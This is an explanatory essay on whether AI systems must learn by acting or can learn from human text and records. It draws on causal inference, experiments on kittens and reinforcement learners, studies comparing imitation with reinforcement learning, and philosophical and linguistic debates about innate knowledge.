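On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's AI also proved that quantum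 Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. On 12 November, Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) reported that physicists appointed by the company had affirmed the computer-checked version, although the company had not released the 1,147-page written proof.

In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Linford (2026) reports in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* that volunteers certified the proof within a day, after dozens of people had run its 17 million lines through the proof checker Lean. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

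These results refute the simplest version of the prediction, that systems built on human text would soon stop advancing in mathematics. They also count against Sutton's 2026 suggestion that nobody could get PhD-level expertise from a system that has stopped learning. If the models' weights stayed fixed while they worked on these problems, as weights normally do in use, fixed networks reached results that no mathematician had.

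But Silver and Sutton's claim was about human data "in isolation", and these models almost certainly learned from more than that. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have said how they trained the models that found the proofs. The usual method is pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, as with GPT-6 Astra. If the mathematics models were also rewarded for proofs that passed a checker, they learned partly from the consequences of their own attempts. Silver and Sutton's leading example of experience, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, learned this way. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

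Both sides can therefore cite the results as support. Patel can argue that a model of human writing was an excellent basis for learning from ground truth, while Silver and Sutton can argue that progress beyond human knowledge came when models began to learn from checked attempts. Separating these explanations would require training similar models without the human text or without the reinforcement learning, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for models this capable.

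In the September debate, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, gave a rough estimate that an intermediate stage of training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning brings models about 80% of the way to their final performance, and said that reinforcement learning refines the result. He was describing general practice. The estimate suggests that synthetic data is less of a mistake in mathematics than Sutton's remarks imply, but it supports Patel less clearly than it seems to, since earlier models may have learned to produce such reasoning through reinforcement learning.

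Sutton told Patel in 2025 that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is more like planning than like learning about the physical world. In 2026 he added that in mathematics and in games like Go the program already has the model it needs: in mathematics, Lean determines what each step of a proof leads to. A theorem follows from axioms already in the training data, so a learner that thinks for long enough can reach it without further information, whereas thinking alone won't usually reveal how quickly a robot's motors wear out. So if learning by acting differs in kind from learning from data, mathematics is one of the last places where we should expect to see the difference.

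People also supplied the questions. A proof checker accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a model can't learn from it which theorems are worth proving. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can "ask powerful questions" or open up profound new fields. Javed similarly holds that current systems can't form new abstractions of their own. Patel answers that AI has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics without that ability. But he still partly agrees with Sutton about learning during use. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that models still lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive because of it.

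### Two attempts to do without human data

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to build the kind of learner they describe. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and by September had hired six senior people it calls cofounders. Its investors Huang and Lin describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The system is supposed to discover everything for itself, from simple movements to intellectual breakthroughs. So far the company has announced funding, staff and a supplier of computing power, but apparently no technical result.

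Huang and Lin also write that the system will learn in "a world built to teach it". That is hard to reconcile with Sutton and Javed's objection to simulations, since people would have to build the world and decide what it should teach. A system that learned only in such a world would learn by interacting, without human examples, but it would still depend on human knowledge.

Oak Lab's plans are closer to Sutton's argument. He and Javed want a single mind that keeps learning from its own stream, forms its own abstractions and uses them to plan. They are aiming for a trillion adjustable numbers running on 20 watts, about as much power as a brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with present memory technology but could be feasible in five to ten years. He also expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first. Sutton said that essentially no systems yet learn a model of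 the world and then plan with it, though he allowed that there might be an odd exception. One is Google DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to predict what mattered in Go, chess and Atari games and planned using those predictions. Javed's narrower claim that no system has done this with abstractions it discovered for itself is more defensible.

Oak Lab has published no results either, although Sutton and his colleagues described their method for continual learning in *Nature* before the company existed. If either company succeeds, the most informative result would be a skill or piece of knowledge that models trained on human data can't acquire even when given the learner's complete records.

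## Watching compared with acting

Sutton gives acting a special place in learning, and statisticians have a more exact reason to do the same. Watching what happens to people who take a drug can mislead us about what would happen if a doctor gave it to everyone.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, sorts questions into three levels that he calls the ladder of causation. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) labels them seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns what we can infer about one thing from another, such as a disease from a symptom. Doing concerns what will happen if we change something. Imagining concerns what would have happened in a particular case if things had gone differently. In general, we can't answer questions at one level using only evidence from a lower level.

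### A drug that seems to do harm

Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 patients, 500 severely ill and 500 mildly ill. Doctors gave a drug to 400 of the severely ill patients and 100 of the mildly ill ones.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

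The drug helped both groups, but patients who took it recovered less often overall because doctors gave it mostly to severely ill patients, who were already less likely to recover. Statisticians call severity a confounder here because it affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

To find how often patients recover if everyone gets the drug, we have to weight the two groups by their share of all patients, not by their share of those who happened to take it:

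- recovery among those who took the drug = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%
- recovery if everyone takes the drug = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%
- recovery if no one takes the drug = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%

Pearl writes the first quantity as P(recovery | drug) and the second as P(recovery | do(drug)), where "do" means that someone sets the treatment instead of leaving it to its usual causes.

If the hospital's record doesn't mention severity, a learner sees only the bottom row. That row fits the true explanation, but it fits equally well with one in which all the patients are alike and the drug lowers their chance of recovery from 70% to 58%. A learner couldn't tell which was true from more records of the same kind, however many there were. A doctor who could choose at random who got the drug would soon find out, so for this record and this question, watching and acting differ in kind.

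The difference disappears if the record also states how ill each patient was, since anyone can then do the calculation above. It also disappears if the record includes a randomised trial. Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide which of 1,000 similar patients get the drug. Each group of about 500 will contain about 250 severely ill patients, and about 70% will recover with the drug and 55% without it. Someone who reads these figures in a journal learns the drug's average effect without treating anyone.

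Even a full table of numbers needs interpretation. Suppose the same table divides patients by blood pressure measured after treatment, so that "severe" now means high pressure. Suppose too that doctors chose whom to treat without regard to their health. The drug would then be raising the share of patients with high blood pressure from 20% to 80%, and high pressure would be preventing recovery. The plain comparison of 58% with 70% would be correct, and it would show that the drug does harm. Pearl argues in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* that learning therefore needs models of how data arise as well as the data. But a note of when the nurse measured the blood pressure is also data, and a language model can read it.

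Acting has limits too. The trial shows that the drug raises recovery by 15 percentage points, but not what share of patients recovered because of it. That share is at least 15%, and could be as high as 45% (the share who would not have recovered without the drug) if the drug also prevented some other patients from recovering. A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range, because nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that an exact answer about an individual requires assumptions about the underlying mechanism, whether the learner acts or reads.

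### Causes in text

Pearl used to argue that machine learning systems only fitted observed data, so they could not get beyond the first level whatever they were trained to optimise. He changed his mind about language models, telling Amstat News (2023) that the restrictions no longer hold because "text may contain information on levels two and three". *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a blog post about the interview, quotes him as saying that he had to reconsider his proof, and that the models can simply cite causal information they have read.

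In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) argues that language models can do something like working out a cause that nobody has written down, which is different from citing the result of a trial. His account is based on the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. To find out which switch controls a light, for example, we flip one switch at a time and leave the others alone. Pietsch thinks pretraining does something similar with words. In the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", changing "dog" to "cat" or "German" to "French" changes the last word, but changing "word" to "token" does not. A model that is wrong about which changes matter will predict some sentences badly, and gradient descent will correct it.

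This works only if the text varies enough. If "word", "dog" and "German" always changed together, the model couldn't tell which of them mattered. Pietsch therefore emphasises the variety of training text over its quantity, and points out that developers delete repeated passages. He also requires the text to include everything that affects the next word, except circumstances whose effects the other words already reflect. The drug record that omits severity doesn't meet this requirement.

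However, changing a word in a text can change which words are likely to follow, even when making the same change in the world would have no such effect. "Storm" is more likely to appear later in a weather report after "the barometer fell" than after "the barometer rose", but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm. Pietsch has a reply for similar cases. Rain makes streets wet, and people in raincoats are only a sign of rain, so a model that is told whether it rained will predict wet streets best by ignoring the raincoats. But if a text mentions the raincoats and not the rain, the same training rewards the model for relying on the raincoats. To learn that raincoats don't wet the street, the model needs text in which one occurs without the other, whether rain or raincoats, or in which somebody reports what happened when they changed one of them. Pietsch has given a plausible account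 of how varied text can reveal causes, but much of what it can reveal depends on people having tried things and written down the results.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Text might also teach a model how to run its own experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, compare this to learning to be a scientist from a textbook. They trained a network only to predict an expert's next action, using records of the expert working with systems of five variables. The causal links between the variables changed from one episode to the next. In each episode, the expert first set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others, then used what it had found to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

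In every system in the training records, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new systems in which D was an important cause of E. It ran its own experiments, found the link and used it, and its rewards were close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert strategy much better than they matched simpler rules, such as relying on correlations or repeating whichever action had given the highest value. In a harder version with ten variables, five of them irrelevant, the network also learned to test only the relevant ones, including in combinations it had never seen an expert test.

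The network learned from stored records how to investigate, but it still had to act to find out how each new system worked. It failed when the researchers let it only observe during the test.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, it had to discover whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. After reading four worked examples in which only two of these features were ever the answer, it could often discover that the third was the answer in a new game, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers suggest that explanations supply part of what Pearl thought was missing from data, because they state which features matter.

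The systems were small and artificial, and the records came from an expert who experimented nearly perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as effective as active learning. But their main point about text is sound. Experimental results don't become mere observations when someone else reads about them.

### The kitten that walked and the kitten that rode

If acting matters only because of the information it produces, two learners that receive the same information should learn the same things, even if only one of them acts. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to test this with kittens raised in the dark. For three hours a day they put pairs of kittens in a lit carousel. One kitten could walk around, and its movements carried the other through a mechanism, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then placed each kitten above a sheet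 of glass that covered a shallow step on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while those that had ridden showed no sign of distinguishing the two sides.

In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether the carried kittens had merely become passive or afraid to move. They covered one of a kitten's eyes while it walked and the other while it was carried. The kitten later avoided the drop when it used the eye that had been open during walking, but not when it used the other. General passivity can't explain this difference, because it would affect the kitten's behavior whichever eye it used.

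Attention might explain more than movement does. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues found that kittens could learn to avoid a drop without walking if they had toy cars to watch. Research on people is similarly divided. Held and Hein had found that people wearing prisms that shifted their view adapted only if they moved their own hands, but several other laboratories found that people also adapted when someone else moved their hands or when they didn't move at all.

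The two kittens in the carousel also didn't receive quite the same input. The walking kitten had signals from its own muscles and could connect each step with the change in view that followed. The other kitten saw the changes without making the steps, so it lacked both some information and the opportunity to act. The experiment can't show which mattered.

### Two players and one set of games

Computer programs allow a cleaner comparison. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built pairs of reinforcement learners with the same kind of network. Only one learner in each pair played an Atari video game, but both trained on the same records of its screens, moves and points, in the same order. The passive learner could make the same moves as its partner and, unlike the carried kitten, had a record of every move its partner made.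 It still generally failed to learn to play well across 57 games.

The failure comes from moves that the active player rarely made. Suppose that in some position, moving left is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 8. The active player estimates both correctly and almost always moves left. The passive learner starts from different random weights and estimates that moving right is worth 12. The records contain too few moves to the right to correct this error. When the passive learner plays for itself, it moves right. If the active player had made the same mistake, it would have moved right, scored less than it expected and lowered its estimate.

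Several of the experiments support this explanation. The passive learner did better when its partner moved at random more often, which gave the records more variety. Further training on the same records made its play worse. In another version, the researchers copied a trained player, stopped the original from learning and trained the copy on the original's games. The copy started with the same abilities, but its play quickly deteriorated in all except the easiest games. The gap shrank substantially when the passive learner could replace 10% to 20% of the records with games of its own, and it vanished when the learner could replace half.

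Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that this kind of network must, for the most part, produce some of its own data to learn to act. But Agarwal and Norouzi had earlier obtained much better results from records alone in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They saved everything a standard program encountered while learning each of 60 Atari games, including its early mistakes, for a total of 200 million frames per game. When trained only on these records, the same type of program usually did worse than the original. But a program that predicted the whole range of possible scores, rather than just the average, beat the fully trained original in most games. It still roughly matched the original when trained on a random tenth of the records.

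The two studies are compatible. Ostrovski's passive learners usually trained on only the latest million moves, and in those experiments a larger store of records reduced their difficulties but didn't remove them. A record, however long, can show what a move leads to only if someone in it tries that move. The passive learner's disadvantage is therefore one of kind for moves missing from its records, and one of degree otherwise. Playing for itself helps mainly because the learner then tries the moves it is wrong about. A fixed set of records would have to be very large and varied to include all those moves by chance.

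### One child's experience as a model's data

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of one child's experience as training data for a neural network. The child had worn a head-mounted camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers trained the network on 61 hours of these recordings, which contained 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned to produce similar internal states for pictures and utterances that occurred together, and different ones for those that did not.

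The researchers then gave it a word and four frames from the child's recordings and had it choose the frame that matched the word. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A network trained on the same frames and utterances, but with the pairings shuffled, scored 26.7%. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored only slightly better than the child's-eye network, at 66.7%. On pictures of single objects against a white background, which looked quite different from the recordings, the child's-eye network scored only 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%.

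So the network learned some links between words and things from sensory contact, without interaction. It had less to learn from than the child, since the recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours and it saw still frames rather than continuous events. But it could go over the same recordings many times, and the transcripts showed where each word began and ended.

One of the network's mistakes was to associate the word "hand" with sand, because people mostly mentioned the child's hands while the child was playing in sand. The two went together in the recordings, as the drug and severe illness did at the hospital. A child could separate them by holding up a hand indoors and hearing what someone called it, but the network could do so only if a recording happened to show this.

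The child's actions had also helped the network, as Vong and colleagues acknowledge. The child had turned towards interesting things, picked them up and held an adult's attention, which affected what the camera recorded and what people said. The result therefore shows that a learner can pick up words without acting, but not that it could do so from a stream in which nobody had acted. Footage from a camera fixed to a wall would be a better test of that.

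### When a model mistakes its own actions for evidence

A learner that has only watched can make mistakes when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, but not on what the expert knew, learns that each box is opened half the time and that whoever opens a box finds a prize.

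Now the model has to choose, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it will infer that the prize is in box 1, since the expert always opens the right box. It then puts its chance of winning at 100% when the chance is really one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its own choice as what Pearl calls an intervention, which is not evidence of where the prize already was.

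The mistake can survive contrary evidence. In another of their examples, there are five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. It should become less confident that this machine is the best:

change in odds from the loss = 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3

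But if it also treats its own choice as the expert's, it adds a second piece of evidence:

change in odds from the choice = 0.6 / 0.1 = 6

The combined effect is 6 × 1/3 = 2, so each time machine 3 fails to pay, the model doubles its odds that machine 3 is better than any given rival. In one simulated run where machine 1 was the best, a model that reasoned this way played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. Models that ignored the evidence from their own choices explored more and tended to find the best machine.

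A language model faces a version of this problem because its own words become part of its input. In pretraining, an earlier statement in a text is evidence about what the writer knew, because people usually have a reason for what they write. If the model guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it then treats its own guess as evidence about the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the input makes the facts clear, and large when it leaves them ambiguous.

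They argue that more demonstrations won't solve the problem in general, even if the collection includes every possible sequence of actions and results. The problem has the same source as the trouble with the drug record, even though it looks like a difference in kind. In both cases, the data omit something that influenced the choices. If the records also included what the expert knew, the model could work out the right answer. Otherwise it needs either assumptions about what is missing or an expert who watches it act and says at each step what they would have done. Training on its own attempts should also help, because the model then encounters cases in which it confidently wrote something wrong.

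### Training on a model's own answers

In post-training, a model can learn by imitating someone else's answers or by being rewarded for its own. Comparing these two methods comes closest to testing Sutton's contrast in language models, though the studies often vary other things besides who produced the answers.

In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025), one model taught mathematics to another. Some learners trained only on the teacher's solutions. Others could also ask one question about each solution and train on the reply. The learners that asked questions did better on all eight sets of test problems. On one set of word problems, a fairly large learner improved on its original score by 23.8% with questions and 16.8% without them, while the smallest learners gained much less from asking. However, the learners that asked questions also had more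 text to learn from. A fairer test would follow the kitten experiment and give a second learner the first one's questions and replies.

Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model under one set of rules and tested it under another. In a street navigation task, the model learned to give directions by compass, such as "turn north", and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts raised its success under the new rule from about 81% to 92%, while imitating correct solutions reduced it to about 1%. In a card game where jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in testing, reinforcement learning raised success from 11.5% to 15% and imitation reduced it to 3.4%. The model still needed some imitation before reinforcement learning, to learn to answer in a usable form.

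The drop from 81% to 1% doesn't show that imitation can't teach a flexible skill. The solutions that the model imitated always followed one set of rules, so it could do well in training without reading the instructions. As with Pietsch's sentences, a model can't learn that something matters if it never changes. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues used the same card game and a puzzle about pushing boxes. When they varied the instructions during training and included written reasoning in the examples, imitation did at least as well as reinforcement learning.

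Training a model on a new task can damage its earlier abilities. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning did less of this damage than training on someone else's answers, even when both methods gave similar results on the new task. The damage depended on how far training had moved the model's probabilities for its answers on that task. A model that learns from its own outputs can only strengthen answers it already sometimes gives, so it tends to find a solution close to its current behavior. Someone else's answers may be just as good but much further from that behavior. When the researchers varied the methods, whether the answers came from the model itself mattered more than whether it also learned from bad answers.

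In 2026 Shenfeld and other colleagues reported a way to get much of this benefit without rewards, in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. The model sees somebody else's worked example and uses it to judge the answers it gives when it can't see the example. It then trains on those judgments. The model learned new tasks better this way than by direct imitation, and forgot less. Its answers had no consequences in the world, so this advantage of training on one's own outputs isn't the one Sutton has in mind.

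An experiment in *RL's Razor* bears most directly on whether the difference is one of kind. A small network was shown a handwritten digit and had to answer with any even digit if the picture was even, or any odd digit if it was odd, so many different sets of answers were correct. A network that already tends to answer "4" for a picture of an 8 can keep doing so, but training it on labels that always give "0" for an 8 forces it to change. The researchers calculated which correct labels would change the network's existing answers least, and trained the network to imitate them. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

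The two methods differ in degree rather than in kind, since a model can learn at least as much from prepared examples as from its own attempts. But the researchers could prepare those examples only because they knew how the network already answered, and the practical way to learn this about a large language model is to have it answer questions.

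## Innate and acquired knowledge

In the digit experiment, the best examples for training depended on how the network already answered. More generally, what a learner gets from data or experience depends partly on what it starts with. Some of what animals start with looks like knowledge they never learned. In *Innateness and Canalization* (1996), André Ariew retells an observation by the zoologist Konrad Lorenz. Female mallards raised only among pintail ducks showed no sexual interest in pintail drakes, but began their own species' courtship when they first saw a mallard drake. If people also start life knowing things, then not all their knowledge comes from experience, and a fair comparison with language models has to include what each learner started with.

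### What "innate" could mean

*Innateness and the sciences* (Mameli and Bateson, 2006) shows that "present at birth" is an inadequate definition of "innate", though many people use it. Much sexual and parental behaviour appears only in adulthood, but people still call it innate. Animals can also learn before birth. Mallard ducklings are better at recognising adult mallards' calls if they heard their own calls while still in the egg.

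Ariew proposes instead that a trait is innate to the degree that it develops in the same way across different environments. Biologists call this canalization, after C. H. Waddington's picture of development as a ball rolling down a valley. The deeper the valley, the harder it is to knock the ball off course. However, people learn some things in almost every environment. For example, nearly everyone learns that water is wet through contact with it.

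In *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance* (2006), Mallon and Weinberg consider whether Ariew could deal with this by counting stranger environments, such as one in which a child has only ever drunk orange juice. The belief would still count as very innate. And if that environment is included, it is hard to see why one with thalidomide, a drug that disrupts the growth of limbs in the womb, shouldn't be, which would make having ten fingers less innate than it seems.

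Imprinting is also hard to classify as innate or acquired. A newly hatched gosling learns to recognise its mother, and later experience does little to change this. The result is the same in almost every natural environment, but a gosling that hatches in front of a person may follow the person instead.

Under another definition, from the philosophers Fiona Cowie and Richard Samuels, a trait is innate if no psychological process, such as learning, produced it. This gives the right answer about water and probably about goslings. But it seems to wrongly count a callus as innate, because friction thickens skin without any psychological process. Samuels can reply that he is defining innateness only for the mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined a harder case, a pill that rearranges the brain's chemistry so that whoever swallows it knows Latin. No psychological process produced this knowledge,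 but nobody would call it innate.

Samuels therefore adds that an innate trait must appear in normal development. Mallon and Weinberg object that this condition seems designed only to exclude such cases, and that it does so, like Ariew's approach, by limiting which environments count. The condition may also exclude too little. In *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, Ritchie gives the example of adolescent depression, which is fairly common and may have a purely chemical explanation, though few people would call it innate.

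Ritchie thinks cognitive science needs only the simplest definition of "innate", which is "not learned". A process counts as learning only if the environment causes its inputs and the process generalises from them by some rule. Early in a mammal's development, for example, the retina produces waves of activity by itself, and these help to adjust the connections between eye and brain. The adjustment follows a rule that neuroscientists also use to describe learning, but Ritchie says the animal isn't learning, because the activity comes from its own eye. The difference between innate and learned can therefore be small, since the same adjustment would count as learning if light had caused the activity.

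Mameli and Bateson examined 26 definitions of innateness and found none entirely satisfactory. They considered eight worth keeping, but warned against assuming that a trait that fits one will fit the others. People readily make this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) describes surveys in which people tended to call a bird's song innate if it was fixed, typical of the species or useful to the bird. Scientists gave similar answers. Someone might therefore show that a trait is useful, call it innate, and wrongly conclude that nothing can change it.

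### What would be innate in a network

Whether a language model's knowledge is innate or acquired depends partly on when its life begins. Before pretraining, a network has an architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and connections, and starting weights, which are usually random numbers. The knowledge that Paris is the capital of France is acquired if the model's life begins at this point, but innate, like most of the knowledge it will ever have, if its life begins when the developer releases it.

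Under Ariew's definition, a network's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France would, oddly, count as highly innate, like the belief that water is wet, because almost any large collection of web text would teach it. Samuels's definition requires us to decide whether gradient descent is a psychological process, and critics doubt that anyone can clearly separate psychological processes from other processes, even in brains.

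Ritchie's conditions work better. Pretraining takes in text from outside and generalises from it by a rule, so what it produces is learned, and only the architecture and starting weights are innate. But engineers can also change a trained network's weights directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues came close to a real version of the Latin pill when they edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

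In *Conceived This Way*, Northcott and Piccinini define a trait as innate to the degree that it was caused by factors inside the organism at the time of its origin. Networks lack the fairly clear time of origin that people have. If a company copies a finished model onto a new machine and we count the copy as a new individual, everything it knows was inside it from the start. We could also count it as the old individual in a new place, but the choice makes no difference to how it works.

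Within a single conversation, a model's trained weights act like innate knowledge. Khurram Javed complained that new input only selects among responses the model was already disposed to give. Nativists, who hold that much of our knowledge or mental structure is innate, describe a similar process called triggering, in which a small cue brings out an ability much richer than the cue.

### The poverty of the stimulus

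The best-known argument for innate knowledge in people concerns grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to learn it without help. Millière and Buckner present this argument from the poverty of the stimulus roughly as follows:

1. What children hear is compatible with many different grammars.
2. The correct grammar is no simpler or more natural than the others, so a general-purpose learner would have no reliable reason to choose it.
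3. Children reliably acquire the correct grammar, without the mistakes that the other grammars would lead to and without explicit correction.
4. So children have innate constraints, specific to language, that guide them to it.

Suppose a child is working out how to form questions. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" One possible rule moves the first "is" to the front, and another moves the "is" of the main clause. Both rules give the same result for every simple sentence, so simple questions give no evidence for one over the other. But the first rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", a mistake that children don't seem to make. Hearing the correct question even once would count heavily against that rule. The argument for innate knowledge therefore depends on how rarely children hear such questions, which linguists dispute.

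In another example from Ritchie, the "one" in "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one" stands for "red ball", which shows that these two words form a unit. Jeffrey Lidz and colleagues found that when adults talking to children used "one" to refer back to earlier words, well under 1% of those uses gave such evidence. They then showed 18-month-olds a yellow bottle and asked whether they could see "another one". The children looked longer at a second yellow bottle than at a bottle of another colour, as if they already took "one" to mean "yellow bottle".

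Language models bear on the second premise, that a general-purpose learner would have no reason to choose the correct grammar. They can't show what children hear or what mistakes children make. After "The keys to the cabinet", modern models give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner conclude that such results challenge the stronger claim that syntax can't be learned from data even in principle. However, a large model is trained on so much text that its data may rule out the wrong grammars. Its success therefore doesn't show what a general-purpose learner would do with a child's data.

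An experiment by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, which Millière and Buckner cite, tests the second premise more directly. The models had no built-in rules of grammar, and their training text contained only sentences in which the subject and verb were next to each other. The text therefore fitted both "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun". When other words later came between the subject and the verb, the models still made the verb agree with its subject. This is evidence against the premise, at least for this part of grammar.

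### How much children and models read or hear

In 2023 the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that large language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children. The gap has since grown. Common estimates are that a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by the age of five. OpenAI lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text for GPT-6 Astra. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is 7.5 trillion words, or roughly 200,000 to 750,000 times as many as a five-year-old has heard.

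These figures count only words. Children also see what people are talking about, hear their tone of voice and get replies. Some of the gap may therefore reflect this extra information rather than innate knowledge of grammar.

Researchers started the BabyLM Challenge in 2023 to find out what a network can learn from less text. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), entrants train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a smaller category, and test them on grammar. The larger limit is roughly the number of words a child hears by age 12 or 13. The organisers reported that the best first-round models, trained within this limit, scored higher on the challenge's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. In the second round, the best entry combined next-word prediction with filling in missing words, and no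 model that also learned from pictures beat the organisers' example models. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues announced a fourth round in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), with the same limits and a new category for models of English, Dutch and Chinese.

These results show that a network can learn much of grammar from far fewer than trillions of words, but not yet that it can do so from what a child hears. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that 39% of the first round's text was realistic for a child; much of the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. Entrants could also train their models on the same text many times. In the second round, models that used more computation generally did better, so limiting the number of words doesn't by itself make the comparison fair.

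A network that learned grammar from a collection of language truly like a child's input would be evidence against the need for innate grammar, but it wouldn't show that a learner can start with nothing. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little input, the trained model depends mainly on its inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. This bias comes from the network's architecture, starting weights and training method. The smaller the collection, the more the result reflects the learner. To decide between nativists and their opponents, we would then need to know whether the successful bias was specific to language.

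### Giving a network a bias by training it

One way to describe a bias is as a prior, the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees any data. Suppose a learner sees the strings AB, ABAB and ABABAB. One hypothesis is a rule, "one or more copies of AB", where each further copy has a probability of one half. The rule gives the three strings probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The other hypothesis is a list of exactly these three strings, each with a probability of 1/3. The probability of all three is 1/64 under the rule and 1/27 under the list, so the data alone slightly favour the list. But if the learner starts out thinking the rule 100 times as probable, because it is simpler, then

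odds on the rule after seeing the strings = 100 × (1/64) / (1/27) ≈ 42

The learner will then expect ABABABAB, which it has never seen.

The computer scientist Yuan Yang and the psychologist Steven Piantadosi wrote a program with a preference for simple rules, and it learned many artificial languages from ten or fewer examples. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to give a neural network the same preference by training it.

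They first used the program's building blocks, such as "followed by", "or" and "one or more copies of", to generate thousands of artificial languages, most of them simple. For each language, they made a temporary copy of the network, trained it on some strings and tested it on others. They then used the copy's mistakes to adjust the original network's weights, so that the next copy would learn such a language more easily. After many rounds, the network had better starting weights but the same architecture and the same method for learning each new language.

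McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages that they had kept out of this training. It learned from about as few examples as Yang and Piantadosi's program, while an identical network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many. The program took between one minute and seven days to learn a language, while the network never took more than two and a half minutes. They then trained the network on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, which would have been too much for the program. The network learned some aspects of English better than an ordinary network did, including recursion, as in "under the vase on the table in the library".

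In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that the starting weights McCoy and Griffiths gave their network are not a prior. A prior keeps influencing a learner as it weighs new data, whereas good starting weights only give it a good place to begin. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each new language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues let training continue, the network became worse at predicting strings it hadn't seen.

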